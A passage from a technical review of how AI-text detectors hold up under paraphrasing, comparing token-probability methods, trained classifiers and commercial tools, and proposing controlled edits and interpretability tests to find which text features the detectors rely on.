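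How closely the paraphraser matches the scoring model may plausibly explain some of the differences between detectors, but this is largely untested. If a detector rates text as machine-like when its scoring model would have chosen similar words, a paraphraser whose word choices resemble the scoring model's should raise the scores, and one whose choices differ should lower them. There is good evidence that detection works better when the generator matches the scoring model. Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three models as writer and scorer, and DetectGPT did best when the two were the same. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.93 on news text by Llama 2 when it used Llama 2's probabilities, and 0.70 with older stand-in models.

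For paraphrasers, the evidence is only suggestive. In *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT with the Falcon models on a mixture of unedited and rewritten machine text. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78 for five of the six generators and 0.49 for GPT-4o, so Falcon's probabilities may be a poor guide to that family of models. If so, a rewrite by GPT-4o-mini would lower scores, as it did on Reddit. Shill and Nandi kept DIPPER as the paraphraser and tried three scoring models. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose with all three, by 0.085 to 0.144, which suggests that the direction of DIPPER's effect does not depend on a close match between paraphraser and scoring model. A proper test would combine several paraphrasers with several scoring models on one set of texts, and use each paraphraser as a scoring model too.

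AUROC before paraphrasing depends on the mix of generators. On unaltered RAID text, log-likelihood's AUROC runs from 0.33 for sampled MPT to 0.98 for greedy GPT-2, and that of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo runs from 0.43 to 1.00. A paraphraser that gave all this text the same style would raise AUROC for the hard generators and lower it for the easy ones, as in the constructed example earlier. This might also explain why raw scores fell on RAID and held on DetectRL, whose four generators are GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. But Shill and Nandi break AUROC down by generator only for unaltered text, and the two datasets also differ in genre. Anyone with the scores could settle the question by computing the AUROC for each generator before and after DIPPER.

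### Newer probability-based detectors

Two methods from 2026 look for a probability signal that survives paraphrasing. Luminol-AIDetect measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling the sentences within each paragraph. Shuffling usually raises perplexity by a larger factor for machine text than for human text, and the method uses a set of fitted curves to classify the text from the two measurements. This signal should be more abstract than word choice because it reflects how sentences depend on their order.

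Luminol-AIDetect was weak against paraphrasing, missing 3.1% of machine texts in unaltered RAID text and 18.7% after paraphrasing. Binoculars' miss rate rose from 1.7% to 13.8%, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 4.4% to 17.1%. Of the eleven alterations in RAID, only synonym replacement hurt Luminol-AIDetect more. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that a paraphrase narrows the difference between a text and its shuffled version. The miss rates for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are much lower here than in Shill and Nandi's results, so the figures in this paragraph are comparable only with one another.

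Part of the weakness may have a simpler explanation. When a paragraph has only one sentence, the method shuffles its words instead. The human texts in this version of RAID are all single paragraphs, while machine-written news articles average almost ten. The procedure therefore scrambles the words of many machine paragraphs but usually only reorders the sentences of human texts. The perplexity ratios fit this explanation. Shuffling multiplied the perplexity of machine text by about 15 in news and poetry, where the machine texts have many paragraphs, but by only 1.5 to 2 in abstracts, books, reviews, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. Some of the signal thus comes from line breaks, and a paraphraser that joined the paragraphs would remove it without changing the order of ideas.

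*Triospect* starts from the observation that rewriting changes a text's expression more than its content. Bao and colleagues collected machine texts that human editors, language models or commercial tools had reworked, and scored them with Falcon models. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and Binoculars from 0.92 to 0.63, while log-rank fell only from 0.78 to 0.66. The normalised detectors thus lost more than the raw one, the reverse of the RAID result. These figures don't isolate the effect of plain paraphrasing, because the collection includes tools sold to defeat detectors, and these caused most of the losses. In Shportko and Verbitsky's *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2025), one such tool cut Binoculars' F1 from 0.75 to 0.55.

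*Triospect* uses a small language model to simplify every incoming text, human or machine, and runs Fast-DetectGPT on both the original and the simplified version. Combining the two scores raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90 on the full collection of unedited and reworked texts. Shill and Nandi also paraphrased every text, which made detection worse, but they kept only the paraphrases' scores. *Triospect* keeps the original's score too, so the simplified version only has to add something that Fast-DetectGPT misses in the original. The method needs labelled examples to learn how to weigh the scores, although about 20 pairs of human and machine texts were enough.

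## Detectors trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier computes its score from millions of fitted weights, whereas a token-probability detector uses a short formula. The classifier's developers choose the examples and labels, but the fitting procedure determines which features of a text affect the score, based on what separates the two sets of examples. This makes it hard to explain why a paraphrase changed a classifier's AUROC, even when the change is large.

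### How developers fit a classifier

Developers usually start from a language model such as RoBERTa, which turns a text into a vector v that reflects its wording and grammar. They add a layer that turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v + b)))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Each training example has a loss, which is −log s for a machine text and −log(1 − s) for a human text. A machine text that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. For each batch of examples, the training software adjusts w, b and usually the language model's own weights to lower the average loss. Shportko and Verbitsky trained a RoBERTa classifier in batches of 16 texts, with four passes through the data.

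The training loss depends only on the scores and the labels, so a classifier can lower it by using any feature that separates the training texts. Suppose the machine examples are all ChatGPT answers, most of which end with a summary, and the human examples are forum posts, which rarely do. A classifier that responds only to closing summaries will do almost as well on these texts as one that responds to the whole style. But a paraphraser that drops the summaries would greatly lower the first classifier's AUROC and barely change the second's.

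*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) concludes from earlier benchmarks that many classifiers overfit to artefacts of particular generators, stylistic cues or traces of the decoding method. In the RAID benchmark, for example, Dugan and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-Large classifier that OpenAI had trained only on GPT-2 text. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts but 33.8% of GPT-4's. RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews. They set a separate threshold for each kind of writing, and RADAR's was 0.022 for news and 0.997 for reviews. One in twenty human film reviews therefore scored above 0.997, while nearly all of ChatGPT's scored below it.

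### The 2024 RAID results

Dugan and colleagues ran twelve detectors on RAID's original machine texts and on DIPPER's paraphrases of them. They define accuracy as the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The last column gives each detector's accuracy on unaltered GPT-2 text.

| Detector | Original | After DIPPER | Change | GPT-2 text only, original |
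|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, fitted to GPT-2 | 56.7 | 72.9 | +16.2 | 96.3 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 96.7 | +11.7 | 99.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base, fitted to GPT-2 | 59.1 | 68.9 | +9.8 | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base, fitted to ChatGPT | 44.8 | 49.2 | +4.4 | 36.7 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 | 68.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6 | 71.8 | −1.8 | 72.1 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 64.0 | −2.5 | 38.8 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 67.3 | −3.6 | 64.7 |
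| LLMDet | 35.0 | 28.5 | −6.5 | 48.2 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 47.2 | −15.4 | 66.6 |
| Winston | 71.0 | 52.6 | −18.4 | 47.6 |
| ZeroGPT | 65.5 | 46.7 | −18.8 | 42.4 |

GLTR and LLMDet are token-probability detectors, and Originality, GPTZero, Winston and ZeroGPT are commercial products. ZeroGPT could not reach a 5% false positive rate on some kinds of writing, so its results are less reliable.

Dugan and colleagues attribute the gains to similarity to the training data. DIPPER is a version of T5, which dates from about the same time as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and learned from similar text. Rewriting by T5 may therefore make a text look more like the examples that the classifier saw in training. To push a score towards the machine end, though, T5's wording would have to resemble GPT-2's output in particular, because OpenAI's human examples were also web text.

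The last column of the table supports this version. The three detectors that gained most are the only ones that caught more than 80% of GPT-2's own text. They are also the only three that gained when Dugan and colleagues replaced words with synonyms suggested by BERT, another model from the same period. Originality's makers do not publish its training data, but it caught 99.1% of GPT-2's text, which suggests that it was trained on some. However, the twelve detectors differ in many other ways, so something else could explain the pattern.

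A direct test would vary only the training data. A researcher could train several copies of one RoBERTa model on the same human texts, each with machine text from a different generator, and then rewrite a single test set with paraphrasers from different periods. Before scoring, the researcher would measure how closely each paraphraser's output resembles each classifier's machine examples, for instance by how often a separate model confuses the two. If Dugan and colleagues are right, AUROC should rise most where the match is closest, so paraphrasing with T5 should raise it for a classifier trained on GPT-2 text, but paraphrasing with a current chat model should not. The researcher would need to separate the results by the generator of the test text, because the GPT-2 classifier already scores near its ceiling on GPT-2 text.

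Shill and Nandi used DIPPER paraphrases to test the RoBERTa classifier fitted to ChatGPT answers. When only the machine texts were paraphrased, its AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.814, although its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 23% to 19%. The AUROC gain disappeared when the human texts were paraphrased too, so DIPPER's wording raised the scores of human text as well. That could be because the wording resembles the classifier's machine examples, or because it is unusual in some way that the classifier happens to treat as machine-like. Paraphrasing the human texts is a useful check, but it cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

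*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) includes an experiment close to the proposed test. It ran OpenAI's GPT-2-based RoBERTa classifier on text from eight open models. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.900 on the originals, 0.806 after a T5-based paraphraser and 0.627 after GPT-3.5-Turbo. The loss was smaller under T5, as the similarity explanation predicts, even though the T5 paraphraser was the one trained to evade detection. But the classifier's AUROC still fell under T5 here, whereas it rose on RAID. Its higher starting point here may account for some of that difference.

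### Training against a paraphraser

If paraphrasing makes a text unlike a classifier's training examples, one remedy is to add paraphrases to the training data. Without them, accuracy can drop considerably. Perrone and Romano cite a 2026 study of fine-tuned classifiers that were almost perfect on ChatGPT's answers but lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy when the answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased.

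Hu and colleagues built RADAR by training a detector and a paraphraser together:

1. They took 160,000 human web documents and had a language model continue each from its first 30 tokens, which gave them a matching machine text.
2. A paraphraser, starting from T5-large, rewrote the machine texts.
3. The detector, starting from RoBERTa-large, scored the human text, the original machine text and the paraphrase, and the software updated it to separate the first from the other two.
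4. The paraphraser's own update rewarded rewrites that the detector had scored as human, so the next round's examples were harder.

With scores oriented so that higher means more machine-like, the detector's loss for a human text h, a machine text m and its paraphrase m′ is

loss = −log(1 − s(h)) − ½ log s(m) − ½ log s(m′)

The loss weights each machine text by one half because there are two for every human text. If the human text scores 0.1, the original machine text 0.9 and its paraphrase 0.3, the loss is 0.76, and the paraphrase contributes 0.60 of it. The next update therefore mainly raises the paraphrase's score.

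These are the average AUROCs over eight generators and four sets of human text:

| Detector | Original | After GPT-3.5-Turbo | After RADAR's own paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.627 | 0.806 |
| Log-rank | 0.904 | 0.426 | 0.209 |

RADAR never saw GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites in training, so its steady average AUROC on them is the more useful result. The change varied by dataset, with AUROC rising from 0.825 to 0.861 on Wikipedia-based passages and falling from 0.820 to 0.763 on English essays by non-native writers. RADAR was also slightly worse than its rivals on unaltered text, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between performance on unaltered and paraphrased text. The trade-off was not strict, since for one generator, increasing the weight on machine texts from 0.5 to 0.6 raised AUROC both before and after paraphrasing.

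RADAR's AUROC was higher on its own paraphraser's output (0.922) than on the originals (0.856). Rewriting cannot add information about the original author, so the gain must come from traces of the paraphraser. RADAR's training encouraged it to detect these traces, because the data labelled every paraphrase as machine text and included no paraphrased human text. Hu and colleagues also paraphrased human news articles, labelled the results as machine text and found that RADAR still detected them. They present this as robustness, but a two-sided evaluation would count these detections as false positives.

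Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) tested RADAR on single sentences in *PADBen*. RADAR separated human from machine sentences with an AUROC of 0.79, and 0.80 after the machine sentences had gone through three rounds of paraphrasing. AUROC was 0.63 when both the human and machine sentences were paraphrased. The comparison is loose, because the last figure involves one round of paraphrasing instead of three and the human sentences went through a mix of three paraphrasers. Still, RADAR's stability when only the machine sentences were paraphrased seems to come in good part from its response to paraphrasing itself.

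### Keeping the original label

The alternative is to paraphrase the human training texts as well and still label them human. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) did this in *DAMAGE* for a classifier built on a 12-billion-parameter language model. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector.

Robustness to paraphrasing can be described as an invariance, meaning that a detector's score s should stay about the same when a rewriting tool T alters a text x, so that s(T(x)) ≈ s(x). If only machine texts go through the tool during training, the classifier can learn the tool's traces as evidence of machine authorship. If both classes go through it and keep their labels, the traces no longer separate them, and the classifier can lower its loss only through features that survive rewriting. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) applies the same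 rule to a classifier that distinguishes degrees of AI involvement. It gives DIPPER's paraphrases the label of the original text, on the grounds that rewriting finished text is not a new act of AI-assisted writing.

Masrour and colleagues tried 19 paraphrasing and "humanizing" tools and trained only on the output of the most fluent ones, which included DIPPER, Grammarly and QuillBot. Rewritten text made up 0.68% of the training data, so they repeated it 18 times. They compared the result with a baseline, the same model fitted without any rewritten text, on student essays:

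| Measure | Baseline | DAMAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten machine essays caught at 5% FPR | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Rewritten machine essays caught at the default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays flagged at the default threshold | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Training on rewritten text seems to have raised detection by 24 points at the default threshold, but it also made the classifier flag about thirteen times as many human essays. At equal false positive rates, the gain was 2.6 points. The two models were closer still on RAID's paraphrases, at 91.6% and 93.0%.

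The baseline therefore had most of its robustness before any rewritten text entered the training data. It had been trained on text from many chat models, and Masrour and colleagues found that many of the rewriting tools are chat models with special instructions. The baseline may have caught rewritten essays because a chat model wrote the final wording. If so, it would also flag human essays that had gone through the same tools. Masrour and colleagues report no false positive rate for rewritten human text, so their results don't establish whether the classifier had learned the invariance. Leaving rewritten human text out of training reduced detection at 5% FPR only from 98.3% to 96.8%, and false positives on unaltered essays hardly changed.

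### Commercial detectors on rewritten text

Companies rarely say how they train their detectors, so outsiders can only test them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote a matching passage for each. Jabarian and Imas then ran every machine passage through StealthGPT, a tool sold for avoiding detection, which makes their test harder than plain paraphrasing. The table gives the range of miss rates across the 24 combinations of genre and generator.

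| Detector | Missed, original | Missed, after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa, fitted to GPT-2 | 1–51% | 15–95% |

For the original passages, Jabarian and Imas set each genre's threshold to the value that best separated the same human and AI texts they were testing, which makes every detector look better than it would on new texts. Even so, the RoBERTa classifier flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages as AI-written.

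Pangram's commercial detector may have done well on StealthGPT because it was trained on that tool's output. Masrour and colleagues trained DAMAGE on text from several fluent tools, including StealthGPT, and Pangram's detector may have had similar training data. It might do as well on unfamiliar tools, but we can't tell from Jabarian and Imas's experiment.

GPTZero's scores allow a rough conversion from miss rates to AUROC. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores lie close to 0 or close to 1. For a detector with only two possible scores,

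AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

GPTZero caught 96.8% of novel excerpts written by Claude Opus 4 and wrongly flagged 0.45% of the human excerpts. If its scores are treated as two-valued, these rates give an AUROC of 0.982, the same value Jabarian and Imas measured. After StealthGPT rewrote the Claude excerpts, GPTZero caught 22.7%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.61 if the scores remained two-valued. With a detector like this, each rewritten text either keeps its high score or drops to the bottom, rather than moving gradually toward the human scores.

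Dugan and colleagues tested GPTZero in January 2024 and found that it lost only 2.5 points on RAID's DIPPER paraphrases. Masrour and colleagues later found that it caught 99.7% of machine-written essays, but 60.0% after a mixture of tools had rewritten them. These results do not show a trend, because the tools, the texts and probably GPTZero had changed between the tests. They do show that no single number describes GPTZero's performance after paraphrasing.

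The F1 of Shportko and Verbitsky's RoBERTa classifier also fell after rewriting with a commercial tool, from 0.759 to 0.659, about half of Binoculars' loss. A drop of 0.1 is not negligible, though they describe it as almost no degradation. They measured F1 after rewriting on about 400 texts, half of them human-written, and F1 before rewriting on a much larger set with a different mix of human and AI text. F1 depends on that mix, so part of either detector's drop may not be due to rewriting.

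### Does lexical diversity explain a classifier's robustness?

Creanga and Dinu, whose verb-sequence detector failed after paraphrasing, also tried to find out what a robust RoBERTa classifier responds to. They took a classifier trained on M4, a collection of human and machine texts, and tested it on machine texts after three rounds of the same Mistral-7B rewriting. They also measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs.

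| | Before | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.9999 | 0.9491 |
| Texts caught at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 95% |
| Verb diversity | 0.766 | 0.924 |

Human texts had a verb diversity of 0.572, so rewriting moved the texts further from human writing on this measure. Creanga and Dinu conclude that rewriting made the texts easier to detect and that the classifier responds mainly to lexical diversity.

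The scores do not support the first conclusion, because the mean score and the share of texts caught both fell. A mean of 0.9491 is about what would result if the scores of one text in twenty dropped to nearly 0 and the rest did not change. Creanga and Dinu give no AUROC for the rewritten texts, so nothing they measured shows an improvement in detection. The classifier still withstood the rewriting well. It also withstood translation into French, then German, then back into English, after which it missed 2% of the texts.

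The evidence for lexical diversity is a correlation in a single detector, and text length complicates it because a short text has fewer chances to repeat a verb. Mistral's rewrites averaged 18 verbs, the original machine texts 50 and the human texts 62. Multiplying these averages by the diversity figures gives roughly 17, 38 and 35 different verbs. By that estimate, human writers and the original generators used about the same number of different verbs, but the human texts were longer.

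The human texts had the lowest diversity of the three groups, but the classifier wrongly flagged 76.3% of them at the default threshold. If low diversity made a text look human, most of them should have passed. Creanga and Dinu give the 76.3% for M4's human texts in one place and for scientific abstracts alone in another. They suggest that the classifier responds to formality. Formality would explain the flagged abstracts better than diversity does.

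Despite this false positive rate, Creanga and Dinu report an AUROC of 1.000 on every kind of text, including abstracts. With an AUROC that high, some threshold should separate human from machine abstracts almost perfectly. But they report that raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives and cut detection to 1.2%, and that no single threshold worked well. Testing thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9999 on abstracts alone would show whether the problem is the threshold or the ranking.

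In another experiment, Creanga and Dinu searched 50 texts for single-word substitutions that would lower the score, and in 49 of them found none that lowered it much. They infer that the signal is spread over the whole text. Lexical diversity is a property of the whole text, but so are formality, sentence structure and the general style of M4's generators. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that correlated features may play a role. Separating these features would require adding repetition to a text while keeping its length and formality the same.

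## Test which features a detector relies on

A controlled edit changes one known property of a text and leaves the others alone, for example by adding repetition while keeping length and formality the same. If the detector's score moves, the detector responds to that property. Several groups have built such edits for formatting, word choice and sentence order. A test that needs only labelled texts, and no detector, takes less work and comes before these edits. The tests that take the most work come last, because they need access to the detector's internal values.

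### Check what the texts give away

A surface probe is a small classifier that uses only properties of a text that ignore which words it contains. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, computed 27 such properties for every text. Four measure size, four describe word shapes (such as average word length and the share of words that occur only once), and ten are rates of punctuation. Four more cover formatting: line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The last five include the rates of digits, capitals and LaTeX commands. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these properties and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The last layer of a trained classifier does the same calculation, but the probe has no earlier layers.

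They ran the probe on ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, each with a human and a machine class. It reached a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997 without access to a single word. Three of the collections show how differently that can come about:

| Collection | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalising the formatting | AUROC of the four formatting features alone |
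|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 |

The arXiv result comes from a formatting difference. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, typically 76 characters per line, while the machine abstracts came back from an API as unbroken blocks. In one arXiv collection, a rule that calls a text human if it contains a double space is right 99% of the time. The physics abstracts don't have this flaw, but a classifier that counts words still separates human from machine texts almost perfectly, largely because their average word lengths differ. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat that as a real difference in style.

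The probe shows which cues the texts contain, but a detector may be unable to use them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on the same arXiv abstracts. RoBERTa's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, keeps line breaks, while DeBERTa's discards them. On M4's abstracts, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.996 and DeBERTa 0.687. The RoBERTa models trained on arXiv text scored 0.333 on all four collections with clean formatting, the macro-F1 of a classifier that gives every text in a balanced set the same label. Normalising the formatting before training raised the average to 0.652.

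To study paraphrasing, it makes sense to run the probe twice against the same human texts, once with the original machine texts and once with their paraphrases. Comparing each feature's AUROC across the two runs shows which cues the paraphraser removed and which it added. If the line-break feature has an AUROC of 0.99 before paraphrasing and 0.55 after, the paraphraser has removed most of the formatting difference between the classes, and that alone will change the AUROC of any detector that relied on it.

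### Edit the formatting and compare with a placebo

Testing whether a detector uses a cue requires changing the cue and scoring the text again. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this for formatting. For each collection, they measured how the human texts and the machine texts use line breaks, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes to get a human profile and a machine profile. They then stripped the formatting from each machine text and applied the human profile, so the words stayed the same but the lines broke where a human abstract's lines would. To check each edit, a program deleted everything except letters and digits from both versions and confirmed that the results matched.

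An edit can also disturb a detector simply by being an edit. The placebo is the same operation with the machine profile, which doesn't move the text towards the human class. Let T be the set of machine texts that the detector catches before any editing, D(x) its decision on text x, and 1[…] a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is

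ARS = (1/|T|) × Σ over x in T of 1[D(impose(x; θ_H)) = human]

ARS(placebo) = (1/|T|) × Σ over x in T of 1[D(impose(x; θ_M)) = human]

ARS(net) = ARS − ARS(placebo)

Suppose a detector catches 100 of 500 machine texts. It misses 60 of those 100 with human formatting and 10 with machine formatting. The net score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so formatting alone reverses half of its correct decisions.

The weakness of this measure is its denominator. A detector that catches few texts probably catches those whose formatting is most typical of machine text, and these are the ones that the edit changes most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer the mean score shift, which covers every machine text and needs no threshold. With s for the detector score, they take the average fall in s under the human profile and subtract the average fall under the placebo. The original score cancels, which leaves

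Δ(net) = mean over all machine texts of [s(impose(x; θ_M)) − s(impose(x; θ_H))]

This is the average difference in score between a text in machine formatting and the same text in human formatting. They tested three public detectors, none trained on these collections: the HC3 detector (a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers and named after its training set), OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output, and RADAR.

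| Collection | HC3 detector: decisions reversed, net | HC3 detector: score shift | GPT-2 detector: decisions reversed, net | GPT-2 detector: score shift | RADAR: decisions reversed, net | RADAR: score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 arXiv | 58% | +0.267 | 23% | +0.121 | 5% | −0.019 |
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 45% | +0.200 | 34% | +0.137 | 18% | −0.006 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 42% | +0.207 | 35% | +0.138 | 12% | +0.013 |
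| CHEAT abstracts | −2% | −0.010 | 0% | 0.000 | 0% | +0.001 |
| IDMGSP introductions | −34% | −0.171 | −1% | −0.005 | 4% | +0.046 |

Re-wrapping the lines of arXiv abstracts reversed 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions. The paper's abstract gives this share as 20% to 27%, but those figures are the score shifts.

The last row is the best evidence that the measure tracks formatting rather than general fragility. In IDMGSP, line breaks indicate machine text instead of human text, since 24% of the machine introductions contain them and none of the human ones do. The placebo, which adds line breaks, reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, while the human profile reversed 7.9%. The detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, whatever their source. The effect disappears in CHEAT, where human and machine texts have similar formatting.

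RADAR's small score shift is hard to interpret because the detector caught only 23% to 33% of the arXiv abstracts. Most of its scores for machine text may have been too low to fall much further. The 18% in the table is about 20 of 113 texts. But the HC3 detector caught only 32% to 44% and its scores moved a lot, so low detection alone probably doesn't explain RADAR's stability.

Shill and Nandi found the same difference on other texts and with cruder edits. When they added extra spaces between the words of RAID's machine texts, the HC3 detector's one-sided AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.07, and with extra paragraph breaks it fell to 0.39. RADAR's went from 0.87 to 0.86 with the spaces and 0.90 with the breaks. Extra spaces carry no information about meaning or style, so the HC3 detector almost certainly uses formatting features.

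This could partly explain the HC3 detector's one-sided gain on RAID after DIPPER. Many of RAID's machine-written news articles have several paragraphs. If DIPPER joins those paragraphs, the machine texts lose a feature that this detector treats as human, and their scores rise. Joining the paragraphs of the original texts without changing any words, then rescoring them, would show how much of the gain comes from the lost paragraph breaks. Lost breaks can't be the whole explanation if the human texts were originally single paragraphs, because DIPPER raised their scores too.

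### Change one level of language at a time

The next group of edits changes the language, not only the layout. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a program to confirm that formatting edits left everything else unchanged, but no program can do this for language edits, so the results need more interpretation.

Replacing words with synonyms tests how much a detector depends on particular words. In Shill and Nandi's test on RAID, synonym replacement kept the meaning closer to the original than DIPPER did (a sentence similarity of 0.92 against 0.87). The seven token-probability detectors lost between 0.167 and 0.290 in AUROC, while RADAR lost 0.008 and the HC3 detector lost 0.028. The two groups differed less clearly in detection rates at 1% FPR. Binoculars dropped from 74% to 30%, but RADAR also lost a third of its detections, dropping from 24% to 16%.

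The results fit better with trained classifiers that respond to some broader pattern, in which no single word matters much, than with Shill and Nandi's explanation that these classifiers rely on word choice and style, which a synonym leaves intact. Their explanation isn't quite right because replacing a word with a synonym changes the word choice.

Synonym substitution usually replaces a word with a rarer one, so for token-probability detectors it changes both the words and their predictability. The AUROC loss from editing only the AI texts also overstates how much information the substitution destroyed, because synonyms make human texts look more human too. When both human and AI texts were edited, the same seven detectors lost only about 0.02 to 0.09. A useful control would swap words for synonyms to which the scoring model assigns the same probability. If the detector's scores stay the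 same, it depends on predictability rather than on the specific words.

A large natural experiment tests features above the level of single words. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers from an editing company, each before and after professional editing. Both versions have the same author, topic and argument. Company rules forbade the editors to use AI for rewriting, so no paraphraser signature can explain the changes. The edits were substantial (a median of 196 per document), but document length and average word length hardly changed.

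Thirteen detectors disagreed about what the editing had done:

| Detector | Type | Change in mean score | Change in share of human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Trained classifier | −0.108 | −10.7 points |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | −0.037 | −4.7 points |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | +0.017 | +1.7 points |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Token-probability | +0.032 | +4.6 points |
| LastDE+ | Token-probability | +0.027 | +5.8 points |

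Fast-DetectGPT scores more fluent prose as more machine-like, presumably because fluent word sequences are more predictable, while MAGE scores it as more human. More editing tended to change the scores more, but the relationship was weak. For MAGE, Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1) was −0.19. Park and colleagues had no machine texts in the comparison, so they could not compute AUROC. Because an editor changes grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure all at once, the experiment shows that a detector responds to polish but not which of these changes it responds to.

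DIPPER's separate settings for word changes and reordering can separate some of these levels. A researcher would paraphrase the same texts at every combination of, for example, 0, 20, 40 and 60 for each setting, and keep the detector and the human texts fixed. The change in AUROC from (0, 0) to (60, 0) is the effect of changing words, and the change from (0, 0) to (0, 60) is the effect of reordering. If the change from (0, 0) to (60, 60) is larger than the sum of those two, the combination has an effect that neither setting has alone. The (0, 0) pass is the baseline because DIPPER is set to make no changes, so any difference from the original texts' scores comes from traces that DIPPER leaves whenever it rewrites.

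The first DIPPER experiments filled in part of this grid. For DetectGPT on GPT2-XL text, nearly all of the drop in detection came from changing words. With the word setting at 60, raising the order setting from 0 to 60 lowered the detection rate only from 8.7% to 4.6%, although a rate of 8.7% could not fall much further. DIPPER's output also may not match its settings, so at each point the researcher should measure how many words it actually replaced and how far it moved the sentences.

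Shuffling sentences isolates order more strictly. The edit keeps every sentence as it stands and puts the sentences of a text in random order. A program can verify it by sorting the sentences of both versions and comparing them. Kendall's τ measures how strong the shuffle is:

τ = (pairs in the original order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

If sentences A, B, C, D become A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A complete reversal gives −1. Plotting the average detector score against τ shows whether the score falls steadily as more pairs reverse. The line should be flat for a detector that ignores the order of ideas.

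Shuffling sentences also produces incoherent text, which neither people nor language models write. A drop in the scores could therefore mean that the detector used the order of ideas or that it reacts to incoherence. Shuffling both the human and AI texts helps, because incoherence alone should change their scores by similar amounts. Keeping the first sentence in place also helps, because a text that opens with "However" is odd for reasons that have little to do with the order of its argument.

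### Look inside the detector

Researchers who have the detector's weights can examine what it computes. The simplest method, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of a single prediction. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages that feature's changes over every possible order of adding them.

Suppose a detector uses two features and its score is 0.5 when neither is known. Knowing only the paragraph count raises the score to 0.7, knowing only the text's compressibility raises it to 0.6, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. The paragraph count adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Compressibility adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.4.

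In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to classifiers built from 30 linguistic features and trained on two benchmarks. The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN CLEF, while the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses were the top features on COLING. The machine texts that the COLING classifier caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts that it wrongly flagged. The human texts that it recognised had a median of 17. It wrongly flagged 2,753 human texts and recognised 967, a false positive rate of 74%, although its F1 was about 80.

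SHAP works well here because the inputs are named features. A neural detector's inputs are tokens, and a list of influential tokens doesn't explain why they matter. SHAP also splits credit between correlated features, such as paragraph count and length, in ways that depend on how the SHAP values are computed.

Sparse autoencoders try to give a neural network's internal numbers names of their own. At each token, a layer of the network holds a vector x. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer vector h, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h:

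h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

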